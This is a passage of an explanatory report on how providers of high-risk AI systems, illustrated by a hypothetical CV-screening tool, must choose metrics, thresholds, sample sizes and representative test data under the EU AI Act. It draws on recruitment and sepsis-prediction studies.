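| Suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | Yes, particularly if recruitment is a feasible and foreseeable use | The maker |
| The terms exclude recruitment, but advertisements show the chatbot ranking CVs | Yes | The maker |
| All materials clearly and consistently exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | No | Possibly the employer |

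The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, because the user decides what to do with it. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The view makes more sense once a user has changed the purpose and become the provider under Article 25. The draft guidelines place the responsibility on the maker if the maker has not excluded any uses.

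The last row of the table is the most troubling for employers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's usage policy forbids filtering job applications with Copilot, but someone in a company does it anyway. It treats this as a fundamental change of purpose for that company. Barry Scannell of William Fry calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

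One recruiter using a chatbot for an afternoon probably would not have this effect. Article 25 applies to a party that modifies the intended purpose, which suggests a decision by the company, such as a standard prompt that the personnel department tells its recruiters to use. An employee who breaks both the maker's policy and the employer's rules looks more like a case of ordinary misuse. But the Act does not specify when misuse becomes a change of intended purpose, and a company that knowingly tolerates the practice would be in a weaker position. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detailed examples.

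If the furniture company does become the provider, it must test a chatbot that it did not build and whose maker may update it at any time. The maker can also refuse to help because it excluded high-risk uses. The draft guidelines give makers more reason to exclude such uses, since a maker that excludes nothing may have to test its chatbot for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and many other sensitive uses. The guidelines and the exception in Article 25 may therefore shift the duty to test from the maker, which is best able to do it, to the furniture company. They would at least give employers a clear reason to buy a tool that its provider has tested for recruitment.

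### A hiring tool built on another company's model

The German company is better placed than the furniture company, because it can negotiate a contract with the maker of its language model. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The supply chain may include several other companies, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

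*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider in this position would have to prove. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist for a human recruiter. They then turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. Some questions directly concern the range of testing, such as which languages the system supports and whether the test data represent the real context of use.

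The hardest questions concern the inside of the model. They cover whether the provider can see the whole computation behind an applicant's score, including the steps that third-party components perform; which features of a CV the provider assumes will predict job performance; and whether a failure in a third-party system could cause errors. A provider using an open model can examine which features influence the score, or describe the calculation's intermediate steps. A provider using a closed model relies largely on its own tests of the outputs and on what the model's maker discloses.

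Punzi and colleagues find that the maker of a general-purpose model has to disclose rather little to companies that build on it. It must give them the information in Annex XII of the Act, which is only part of what it must give the AI Office and national authorities on request. The fuller set, in Annex XI, includes details of training methods and the reasons for key design choices. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely keeps this division. The AI Office may recommend standard contract terms, but the researchers report that it has not yet published any. The company that releases the hiring tool is still responsible for the tool's conformity assessment.

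A provider can still test in many contexts despite these gaps. The German company can send thousands of Polish CVs to a closed model and compare the rankings with recruiters' decisions. Punzi and colleagues suggest other tests that need no inside access, such as creating varied applicant profiles to look for bias, or removing an item from a CV to see how the score changes. But if the company does not know how much Polish text the model learned from, or which weaknesses its maker has already found, it may thoroughly test the wrong contexts. It will also struggle to explain a poor result.

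The study identifies these gaps by analysing the law and the likely evidence. It does not measure how often real providers fail to get what they ask for, and the researchers have not yet tested the checklist in user studies. A large bank can demand more from a supplier than a firm with sixty employees can. The best time for the German company to ask for test access is before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another model.

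## Metrics and thresholds set before the test

Once the German company knows which countries, languages and jobs its tests must cover, it has to decide what to measure and how good the results must be. The Act leaves both decisions to the company but requires it to make them before it runs the tests.

### The wording of Article 9(6) and 9(8)

Article 9(6) of the European Commission's consolidated text requires tests to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Article 9(8) requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose".

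The Act does not define "perform consistently". Recital 74 applies the phrase to a system's whole lifecycle, so the CV tool should not get worse over time. The phrase could also mean that the tool works equally well for different jobs and countries, or that it gives the same CV the same score twice. A tool that always ranked older applicants last would be consistent, so the tests must also show that the CV tool has the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 requires.

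A metric is the quantity a test measures, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for "preliminarily defined" metrics, which could have meant provisional ones. The Act's final wording, "prior defined", makes it clearer that the metrics must come before the test. But the Act does not specify how long before, and the company does not have to file the metrics with an authority in advance.

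A probabilistic threshold is the level the system must meet, stated as a probability. For example, the company might decide that the tool must wrongly reject under 5% of qualified applicants. The Act does not define this term either. A stricter possible reading would require the company to show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the true rate is under 5%. A small test could find a rate under 5% without providing that confidence, so it would pass only on the looser reading.

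The metric and the threshold must be appropriate to the intended purpose, and a familiar metric may not be. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well across the whole population. The Commission has told the European standards bodies that "accuracy" in the Act means a system's ability to perform its task, and that they should not confuse it with the statistical metric of the same name.

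The Act therefore does not settle which metric the company should use, what level the tool must reach or how much evidence is enough.

### Why the thresholds must come first

A company that sees its results before choosing a metric or deciding which cases to count can make choices that make the tool look good. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. The main set-up agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the figure rose to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. A provider could improve its results in the same way by dropping "unclear" CVs after the test.

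Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose the CV tool's true rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants is 6%, above the 5% limit. In a test with 200 qualified applicants, it has about a 23% chance of scoring under 5% by luck. If the company ran the test three times with new applicants and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 55%. The company should therefore also set the number of attempts and the rules for excluding cases in advance, although Article 9(8) mentions neither.

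Software can help enforce these commitments. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a program that reads each metric and threshold from a file, runs the test and compares the results. In its strictest mode, it halts the process as soon as the system misses a threshold. The researchers tried it on two systems in high-risk categories. If the file carried a reliable date, an authority could check that the threshold was set before the test, but not whether it was sensible.

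The company may discover during development that it chose a poor metric. Article 9(8) lets providers test at any time before release and does not forbid them to change the metric. But the company should record its reasons for the change and run the final test on CVs it has not used before. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that a test is invalid if any information about its samples has reached the training process, even through the engineers' knowledge.

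### Which errors matter

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them are qualified. The tool "rejects" an applicant by giving a score below the cut-off for the shortlist. The company has two versions of the tool and can describe their results with several common metrics:

- The false rejection rate is the share of qualified applicants that the tool rejects.
- Recall is the share of qualified applicants that it shortlists, so recall and the false rejection rate add up to 100%.
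- Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.
- Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of all applicants whom the tool sorts correctly.
- The F1-score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 194 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected | 6 | 40 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 56 | 10 |
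| Unqualified and rejected | 744 | 790 |
| False rejection rate | 3% | 20% |
| Recall | 97% | 80% |
| Precision | 78% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| F1-score | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Version B has better precision and accuracy, but it wrongly rejects 40 qualified people instead of 6. The F1-score does not reflect this difference at all. Even a tool that rejected everyone would be 80% accurate. A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI agency, AESIA (2025), recommends comparing systems with trivial ones like this tool to put their scores in perspective.

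The choice of metric therefore affects whom the tool's errors harm. Low precision wastes recruiters' time, while low recall deprives qualified people of a chance at a job. Employers, who pay for the tool, see every unqualified person on the shortlist but rarely learn about the qualified people left out. A company that listened only to its customers would probably choose version B.

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so version B scores better, with 50 errors to version A's 62. If the company decided that one wrongful rejection was as bad as two unqualified people on the shortlist, version A would score better, with a weighted total of 68 to version B's 90. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a weight exists is a value judgement. They favour reporting the metrics separately so that an outsider can see the trade-off. The company must then set a threshold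 for each metric, and a stricter threshold for one metric still gives that metric priority.

Other metrics suit the tool's other functions. In an example from AESIA's guide, the provider of a system for promoting employees chooses discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when a ranking places the best people near the top. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes calibration among its checks. If the CV tool is well calibrated and gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about 80 of them should turn out to be suitable. Neither metric measures how many qualified people the tool rejects.

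### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose the company chooses version A and a limit of 5% on wrongful rejections. The tool has rejected 6 of 200 qualified applicants, or 3%, so it passes. A different 200 applicants would probably have produced a different figure, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the 3% is. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be over the limit.

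The interval contains every possible true rate p that satisfies this condition, where n is the number of qualified applicants in the test:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true rate of 5% and 200 applicants, the right-hand side is about 3.0 percentage points. The observed rate of 3% is 2 points below 5%, so the test cannot rule out 5%. With 2,000 applicants, the right-hand side is about 1 point, so the same observed rate does rule out 5%.

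| Wrongful rejections | Qualified applicants tested | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Is the whole interval under 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | No |
| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% | Yes |
| 60 | 2,000 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.8% | Yes |

The closer the observed rate is to the 5% limit, the larger the test has to be. At an observed rate of 3%, the company would need about 460 qualified applicants to bring the whole interval under 5%. At 4%, it would need more than 1,800. If one applicant in five is qualified, finding 460 qualified applicants means collecting and assessing about 2,300 CVs.

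A test with no failures can also be misleading. Under the "rule of three", if a system passes all n test cases, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. The company would therefore need to test about 60 qualified applicants, with no wrongful rejections, to support a claim that the wrongful rejection rate is under 5%.

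This matters most when the company divides its applicants into groups, which it should do because an average can hide a group for which the tool fails. If the company spread 200 qualified applicants evenly over two kinds of job in three countries, each combination would contain about 33 people. Even if the tool rejected none of the 33 Polish warehouse workers, its true rejection rate for such workers could be as high as 9%.

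Article 9(8) does not set a sample size or confidence level. A company with sixty employees may struggle to collect 2,000 suitable CVs. Nessler and colleagues accept that valid tests can take great effort, which they consider unavoidable for many applications. A small company could reasonably run a smaller test, but it should then either require a better observed result, such as 3 rejections in 200, or disclose the uncertainty.

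The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the company picked its test applicants at random from the people who will apply, and that it knows which of them were qualified.

### Deciding who was qualified

A CV does not include a correct answer to check the tool against. The company could use recruiters' past decisions, but the tool would score well by repeating their mistakes, including any prejudice against older applicants. It could use later job performance, but only for people an employer hired. It could ask a panel of experts to assess every CV afresh, but this costs more and still depends on the experts' judgement.

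The checklist by Punzi and colleagues covers this problem with questions about how providers chose the labels for their test data, how they selected the people who assigned them, whether those people work for the organisation and whether the process included a variety of perspectives. For example, a panel of the German company's own staff might know little about Spanish vocational certificates and label qualified Spanish applicants as unqualified. If the tool made the same mistake, the test would count its rejections as correct.

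Small changes in the labels can reverse the result. Suppose a second panel reviews the applicants whom the tool rejected and decides that eight of the "unqualified" ones were qualified. The false rejection rate rises from 6 in 200 to 14 in 208, or 6.7%, and the tool fails even though the software hasn't changed. The Wilson interval doesn't account for such errors, because its calculation assumes the labels are correct. The company should therefore write down its definition of "qualified" before the test, have at least two people assess each CV without seeing the tool's score, and report how often they disagree. If they disagree about one applicant in ten, the difference between a false rejection rate of 3% and one of 5% means little.

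### When the answers change between runs

Unlike most traditional software, a language model may give different outputs for the same input, so an applicant with the same CV could make the shortlist on Monday but not on Tuesday.

Yorke measured this effect by running the main GPT-4o set-up five times, unchanged, on the same 1,200 questions, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the questions, and 5.42% of the questions changed topic at least once. Differences between set-ups had a larger effect. All eight set-ups scored between 68.2% and 70.3% against the human coders, yet they disagreed on the topic of 24.3% of the questions. Some of that variation may reflect changes to the model over time, because Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the original experiment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and sorting questions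 differs from scoring applicants, so the company would have to measure its own tool.

Different runs can agree on a wrong answer. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but the human coders chose another. The company therefore needs to test accuracy as well as stability.

Article 9(6) requires consistent performance but, as Yorke notes, does not specify a statistic for measuring agreement between repeated runs. A guide from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but it does not set an acceptable level of agreement either.

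Without such a statistic, the company has to decide how to count an applicant whose result varies. Suppose it runs the tool five times on 200 qualified applicants. The tool rejects four of them every time and another ten in just one run each. On average, it wrongly rejects six people per run, or 3%, but it wrongly rejects 14 people, or 7%, at least once. The average is the better estimate of how many people the tool will wrongly reject in use, when it normally reads each CV once. The 7% figure counts in full the ten people whose result depends partly on luck. The company could reasonably set a threshold for each measure, but it must not choose between them after seeing the results. It also must not treat five runs on 200 people as a test of 1,000 people, because the extra runs add no new applicants.

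An applicant's result can also depend on which model the developer happened to choose. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, so an applicant rejected by one might have succeeded under another. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers train several comparable models and measure how often they disagree about each case. They argue that the Act supports this, because providers must document accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". That phrase may refer only to kinds of people, since a provider cannot know before release who will apply. Still, a recruiter would benefit from knowing that comparable models split almost evenly on a particular applicant.

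### What the company must record and disclose

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The company must also explain why its metrics suit the system. It must include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which on a natural reading covers tests the system failed.

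Authorities can demand this file, but employers do not automatically receive it and rely on the instructions for use. Article 15(3) requires the company to declare the tool's accuracy levels and metrics in those instructions, and Article 13 requires further details.

| Information | Technical documentation | Instructions for employers |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and accuracy levels | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | When appropriate |
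| Reasons for choosing the metrics | Yes | Not required |
| Test logs and signed reports | Yes | Not required |

Neither list expressly mentions confidence intervals, the number of runs or when the company set its thresholds. AESIA's guide, however, recommends a "model card", a short standard description of the model, that explains how the provider estimated uncertainty, whether a figure is an average of several runs and why the provider chose its cut-off scores.

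The company could truthfully declare "97% recall", but employers would learn much more if it wrote that the tool wrongly rejected 6 of 200 qualified applicants in one test, and that the true rate of such rejections probably lies between 1.4% and 6.4%. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements about performance, which is a reason to prefer the longer version.

### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

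Article 9(8) contains no figure that would stop a provider from setting its limit for wrongful rejections at 20%. In 2023, Nessler and two colleagues wrote that the draft Act "grossly fails to define any level of testable quality requirements" despite requiring a huge volume of documentation. One of those colleagues, Thomas Doms, works for TÜV Austria, a company that tests and certifies products and could gain business from stricter rules. But the final Act still contains no minimum figure.

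Other provisions limit the provider's freedom. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and an authority can challenge the provider's reasons for its metrics. But for most Annex III systems, the provider makes the first judgement alone, with little guidance. In its description of the draft risk management standard, StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, says there are many methods for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but too few for fundamental rights. Its example is a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects for an education programme, a case much like that of a wrongly rejected job applicant.

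Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that uniform thresholds cannot work for such a wide range of uses. Even for a single disease, the right threshold depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should perform better than they do, but a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Comparing the system with people still requires someone to choose between the average professional and the best one as the benchmark. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants halves the harm if recruiters wrongly reject 10%, but more than doubles it if they reject only 2%.

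This reply rules out one number for every high-risk system, but Nessler and colleagues want minimum requirements based on a risk analysis of each application. The minimum for hiring tools could therefore differ from the one for cancer detection. Article 15(2) may offer a way to set these minimums, since it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In April 2026, however, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

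*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a compromise for robustness tests that could also work for accuracy. The provider's threshold is the higher of a minimum for the field and the level the provider claims in its documentation minus a tolerated drop. If the minimum recall for hiring tools were 90%, a provider that claimed 97% and tolerated a drop of 2 points would have to reach 95%, while one that claimed 80% would have to reach 90%. The formula prevents providers from passing by claiming a low level, but only if somebody sets the minimum.

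The Act requires each provider to declare its metrics but lets each choose different ones, so the instructions for two competing tools may have no figures in common. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that providers should declare and justify their choice of metrics in a standard format, so that authorities can compare them. An employer could then see, for example, if one hiring tool wrongly rejects four times as many qualified people as another.

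## Test data that reflect the place of use

Test results for two hiring tools can mean different things even when the metric and threshold are the same, because the results depend on whose CVs are in the test. Article 10 contains the Act's most direct rule on this.

### What Article 10 requires

Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people whom the system will assess. Paragraph 4 adds that data sets must take account of the features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.

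The Act does not define these four adjectives. For the CV tool, they might mean the following:

| Setting | What might differ |
|---|---|
| Geographical | Languages, school certificates, job titles and the usual layout of a CV |
| Contextual | Recruitment by private companies or by public bodies, which often follow fixed selection rules |
| Behavioural | How boldly applicants describe themselves, and how many write their CVs with a chatbot |
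| Functional | Whether the tool picks ten people from 50 applications or from 5,000 |

Several of these examples come from the checklist by Punzi and colleagues, which also includes a question about whether the provider treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent. Testing a tool only on German CVs will not show whether it undervalues Spanish vocational diplomas.

The words "sufficiently" and "to the extent required" in Article 10 make it hard to tell how closely data must match the place of use. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts judged whether sample AI systems complied with the article. One expert gave a low probability of compliance to a system whose developer had used some regions as stand-ins for others known to be different, but did not give the lowest score because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements". An expert gave a moderate probability to another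 system, which was built mostly on urban transport data and left out suburban areas. These are individual opinions, but they suggest that leaving out a place makes a finding of compliance less likely without ruling it out.

Article 10(3) also lets a provider meet the standard through a combination of data sets, so the German company could assemble one set of CVs per country. Read literally, it might also let the company put all its Spanish CVs in the training data and none in the test data. But Article 9(6) requires tests to ensure that the tool performs consistently for its intended purpose, which includes use in Spain.

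### Training, validation and testing data

Developers use training data to adjust a model's internal parameters, and validation data to compare versions and choose settings, such as when to stop training. The Act reserves testing data for an independent evaluation before release. A developer who keeps adjusting a tool until it does well on the test CVs is using them as validation data.

In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) used 80% of their hospital records for training, 5% for validation and 15% for testing. They divided the records before filling in missing values, so that no information about the test patients could leak into training.

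The same person's data should not appear in both the training and test sets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss skin cancer data with several photographs of the same patient, where splitting by patient better shows how a model will perform on new patients. The German company should likewise keep all of a person's applications in the same set, even if that person applied for four jobs.

Under Article 10(6), if a system is developed without training AI models, the data requirements apply only to the testing data. It is unclear whether this covers the German company if it uses another company's language model unchanged, since the model was trained, though not by the German company. Punzi and colleagues, whose hypothetical recruitment system works this way, ask their Article 10 questions only about testing data. On that reading, the company has to prove suitability for Poland and Spain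 only for the test data.

Keeping test data separate from training data does not make them varied. If the company collects 5,000 German CVs and holds back 15% at random for testing, the test will show only how the tool performs on other German CVs.

### The presumption in Article 42

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a high-risk system trained and tested on data "reflecting" its intended setting "shall be presumed to comply" with Article 10(4). This looks circular, because to benefit from the presumption the provider must show that its data reflect the setting, and a provider that can show this has already met Article 10(4), which only requires the data to take the setting into account.

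Unlike the Act's other presumptions, the one in Article 42(1) gives an inspector nothing to check separately. When a company follows a harmonised standard, for example, an inspector can separately check whether it did what the standard prescribes.

The presumption may still be modestly useful because it could shift the burden of proof. Suppose the company tests its tool on 1,000 real applications from employers in all three countries. If the origin of the data is enough to trigger the presumption, an authority that disagreed would have to identify what the data missed, such as applicants with vocational certificates. But Article 42 does not confirm that origin is enough, and an authority could reply that data with so few vocational certificates do not reflect the setting.

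The words "trained and tested" also make the presumption harder to claim for companies that build on someone else's model. The German company knows which CVs it used for testing, but probably not which texts the language model was trained on, so it may be unable to claim the presumption.

Even a provider that can claim the presumption gains little from it. The recital behind the rule (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 122*) limits the presumption to "the relevant measure" within the data governance requirement. The provider must still show that its data are representative and largely free of errors under Article 10(3), and that it has looked for biases and gaps under Article 10(2). The presumption also does not cover test results, which fall under Articles 9 and 15. A provider could keep the presumption even if its tool wrongly rejected a third of qualified Spanish applicants in a test whose data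 reflected Spain perfectly.

### Why performance changes from place to place

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. Suppose the CV tool learned from German data that people with many short contracts tend to be unreliable. If short contracts are common in Spain, the tool will mark down applicants there for an ordinary work history.

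The best-documented examples come from hospitals, where software predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most studies report AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

The US software company Epic supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

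Different definitions of sepsis explain at least part of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy this study found, though the study is often cited as a warning about using AI systems in new places. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and did not credit the model for alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

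Later studies give better evidence that performance depends on the hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same Epic model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

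Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the Michigan hospital, where that score was 14, had used the cut-off of 37 from Emory in Atlanta, it would have missed many more cases.

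Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis. Because all four systems had adjusted the model first, the study cannot show how the model would perform without adjustment.

The German company could have the same problem with its cut-off for the shortlist. Even if the tool ranks applicants well within each country, a cut-off that excludes few qualified Germans might exclude many qualified Spaniards. The company would have to check both the ranking and the cut-off in each market.

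Tan and colleagues studied a model that predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Its original developers had used only records from a Boston hospital. Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on different combinations of data from about 50,000 intensive care admissions in Boston and 22,000 in Amsterdam. The table gives the AUROC for each combination. The figure for training and testing in Boston comes from the original study.

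| Trained on | Tested on Boston patients | Tested on Amsterdam patients | Tested on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 | – |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 | – |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For each hospital, the model trained on local patients did best, the one trained on both hospitals' patients came second, and the one trained only on the other hospital's patients did worst. The two hospitals kept quite different records. One common blood measurement was missing 86.5% of the time in Amsterdam, compared with 0.5% in Boston, and Amsterdam recorded ages only in bands.

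The combined score of 0.86 is higher than the same model's score in either hospital, probably because positive cases were 16 times as common in the Boston test data as in the Amsterdam data. A model can do well on the mixture partly by giving Boston patients higher scores, which does not help a doctor in either city decide whom to treat. A provider that published only the combined figure would overstate how well its model worked at each hospital.

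A model's performance does not always fall at a new site. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test of Sepsis Watch, a model introduced at Duke University Hospital, covering 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* reports that the model performed strongly across health systems, but that such results are uncommon.

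None of these studies concerns hiring, and one cannot predict how much a CV tool's performance would drop from the drop seen in a hospital. Similar evidence would also be harder to produce for recruitment, because nobody can easily check who was qualified. But differences in records, populations and local habits affect CVs at least as much as they affect blood tests.

### One tool in three labour markets

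The remedy is to report results separately for each site, language and group, alongside the total. Suppose the German company tests its tool on 1,000 qualified applicants and has set a limit of under 5% for wrongful rejections. These are the invented results, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| Market | Wrongly rejected | Qualified applicants tested | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24 | 800 | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.4% |
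| Poland | 8 | 160 | 5.0% | 2.6% to 9.6% |
| Spain | 12 | 40 | 30.0% | 18% to 45% |
| Total | 44 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 3.3% to 5.9% |

The total is under the limit, although the tool wrongly rejects nearly one in three qualified Spaniards. The total is an average weighted by each country's share of the test:

0.80 × 3% + 0.16 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 4.4%

Spanish applicants make up only 4% of the test, so their result barely affects the total. The tool could have rejected 17 of the 40 Spaniards and still passed. The total also depends on the mix of applicants. If the Spanish share rose above 6.25%, and Germany and Poland stayed in the same proportion to each other, the total would exceed 5% even though the tool hadn't changed.

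Forty people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the tool has failed in Spain. Even the lower end of the Spanish interval is more than three times the limit, and if the true rate were 5%, the chance of 12 or more wrongful rejections among 40 people would be less than one in a million. In Poland, the measured rate of 5.0% is not under 5%, but the interval is too wide to show whether the true rate is acceptable, so the company should test more Polish applicants.

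A small sample can be enough to reveal a large failure but not to prove that the tool works. If the company repaired the tool and then saw no wrongful rejections among 40 new Spanish applicants, the true rate could still be about 7.5%, by the rule of three.

The original sample may have been representative, since 40 in 1,000 is the right proportion if Spain supplies 4% of all applicants. Punzi and colleagues' checklist includes questions on whether each group's share matches the expected pool of applicants and whether the sample is large enough once the provider divides it into groups. The company can satisfy both by testing more applicants from Spain than their share would suggest, then weighting each group's results by its real share when calculating the overall result.

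Dividing people by one characteristic at a time can also leave gaps. Many developers use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that stratifying by several characteristics requires either a very large data set or a compromise in which each characteristic has the right share but the combinations do not. For example, the 40 Spaniards might include 20 women and 20 men, and 20 office and 20 warehouse applicants. But if all the women applied for office jobs, the test would contain no women who applied for warehouse work.

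The company cannot test every combination, and the more groups it checks, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. It should therefore choose the groups before the test, as it does its thresholds, and use new CVs to retest any group that fails.

No article expressly requires a system to pass in each country. Article 10(4) concerns the data, and Annex IV requires the provider to document accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used, without setting a minimum for each. But a provider that names Spain in its instructions would struggle to defend a 30% rate there as an "appropriate level of accuracy" under Article 15. It would have to fix the tool or withdraw it from the Spanish market.

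### Using sensitive data to find bias

The company can sort CVs by country and language without asking applicants anything, but it usually cannot tell who is disabled or belongs to an ethnic minority. EU data protection law treats disability and ethnicity as special categories of personal data, along with religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. It generally forbids companies to process such data. Age and sex are not special categories, so the company can compare results by age and sex under the ordinary data protection rules.

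This creates a conflict between looking for bias and protecting privacy. *It's complicated* (2025) presents the Act's exception for bias detection as an attempt to resolve it, and notes that the exception gives providers a right rather than another burden. In the Omnibus, the European Union moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

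- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
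- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Under the first condition, the company should begin with invented CVs. It could submit each CV twice, once with a typical German name and once with a Turkish one, and compare the scores. A consistent difference would reveal bias without any sensitive data about real people. But the CVs of real applicants with Turkish roots may also differ in their schools, languages or voluntary work, and invented CVs contain only the differences that their author thought of. If the company can explain what the invented CVs leave out, it has a reasonable case for using real data.

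The ban on sharing could cause more trouble. If the German company's language model runs on another firm's servers, each test sends a CV to that firm. The company can keep a separate list of applicants' ethnicity to itself, but the CV itself may mention a disability or a job at a trade union. The ban also seems to stop small providers from pooling sensitive data to get larger samples. Punzi and colleagues include external vendors, auditors and cloud providers among the parties that should not have access to a provider's sensitive data.

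The duty to delete can also make a bias test harder to repeat. If the company replaces its language model a year later, it may no longer have the original data and would have to collect new data from new people.

The company can use Article 4a now, a year before the testing duty begins. According to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, providers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same conditions, because bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system. A large Spanish employer could therefore check the tool on its own applicants, though Article 4a does not require it to. The provider must examine its data for bias under Article 10(2).

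### Cost and privacy

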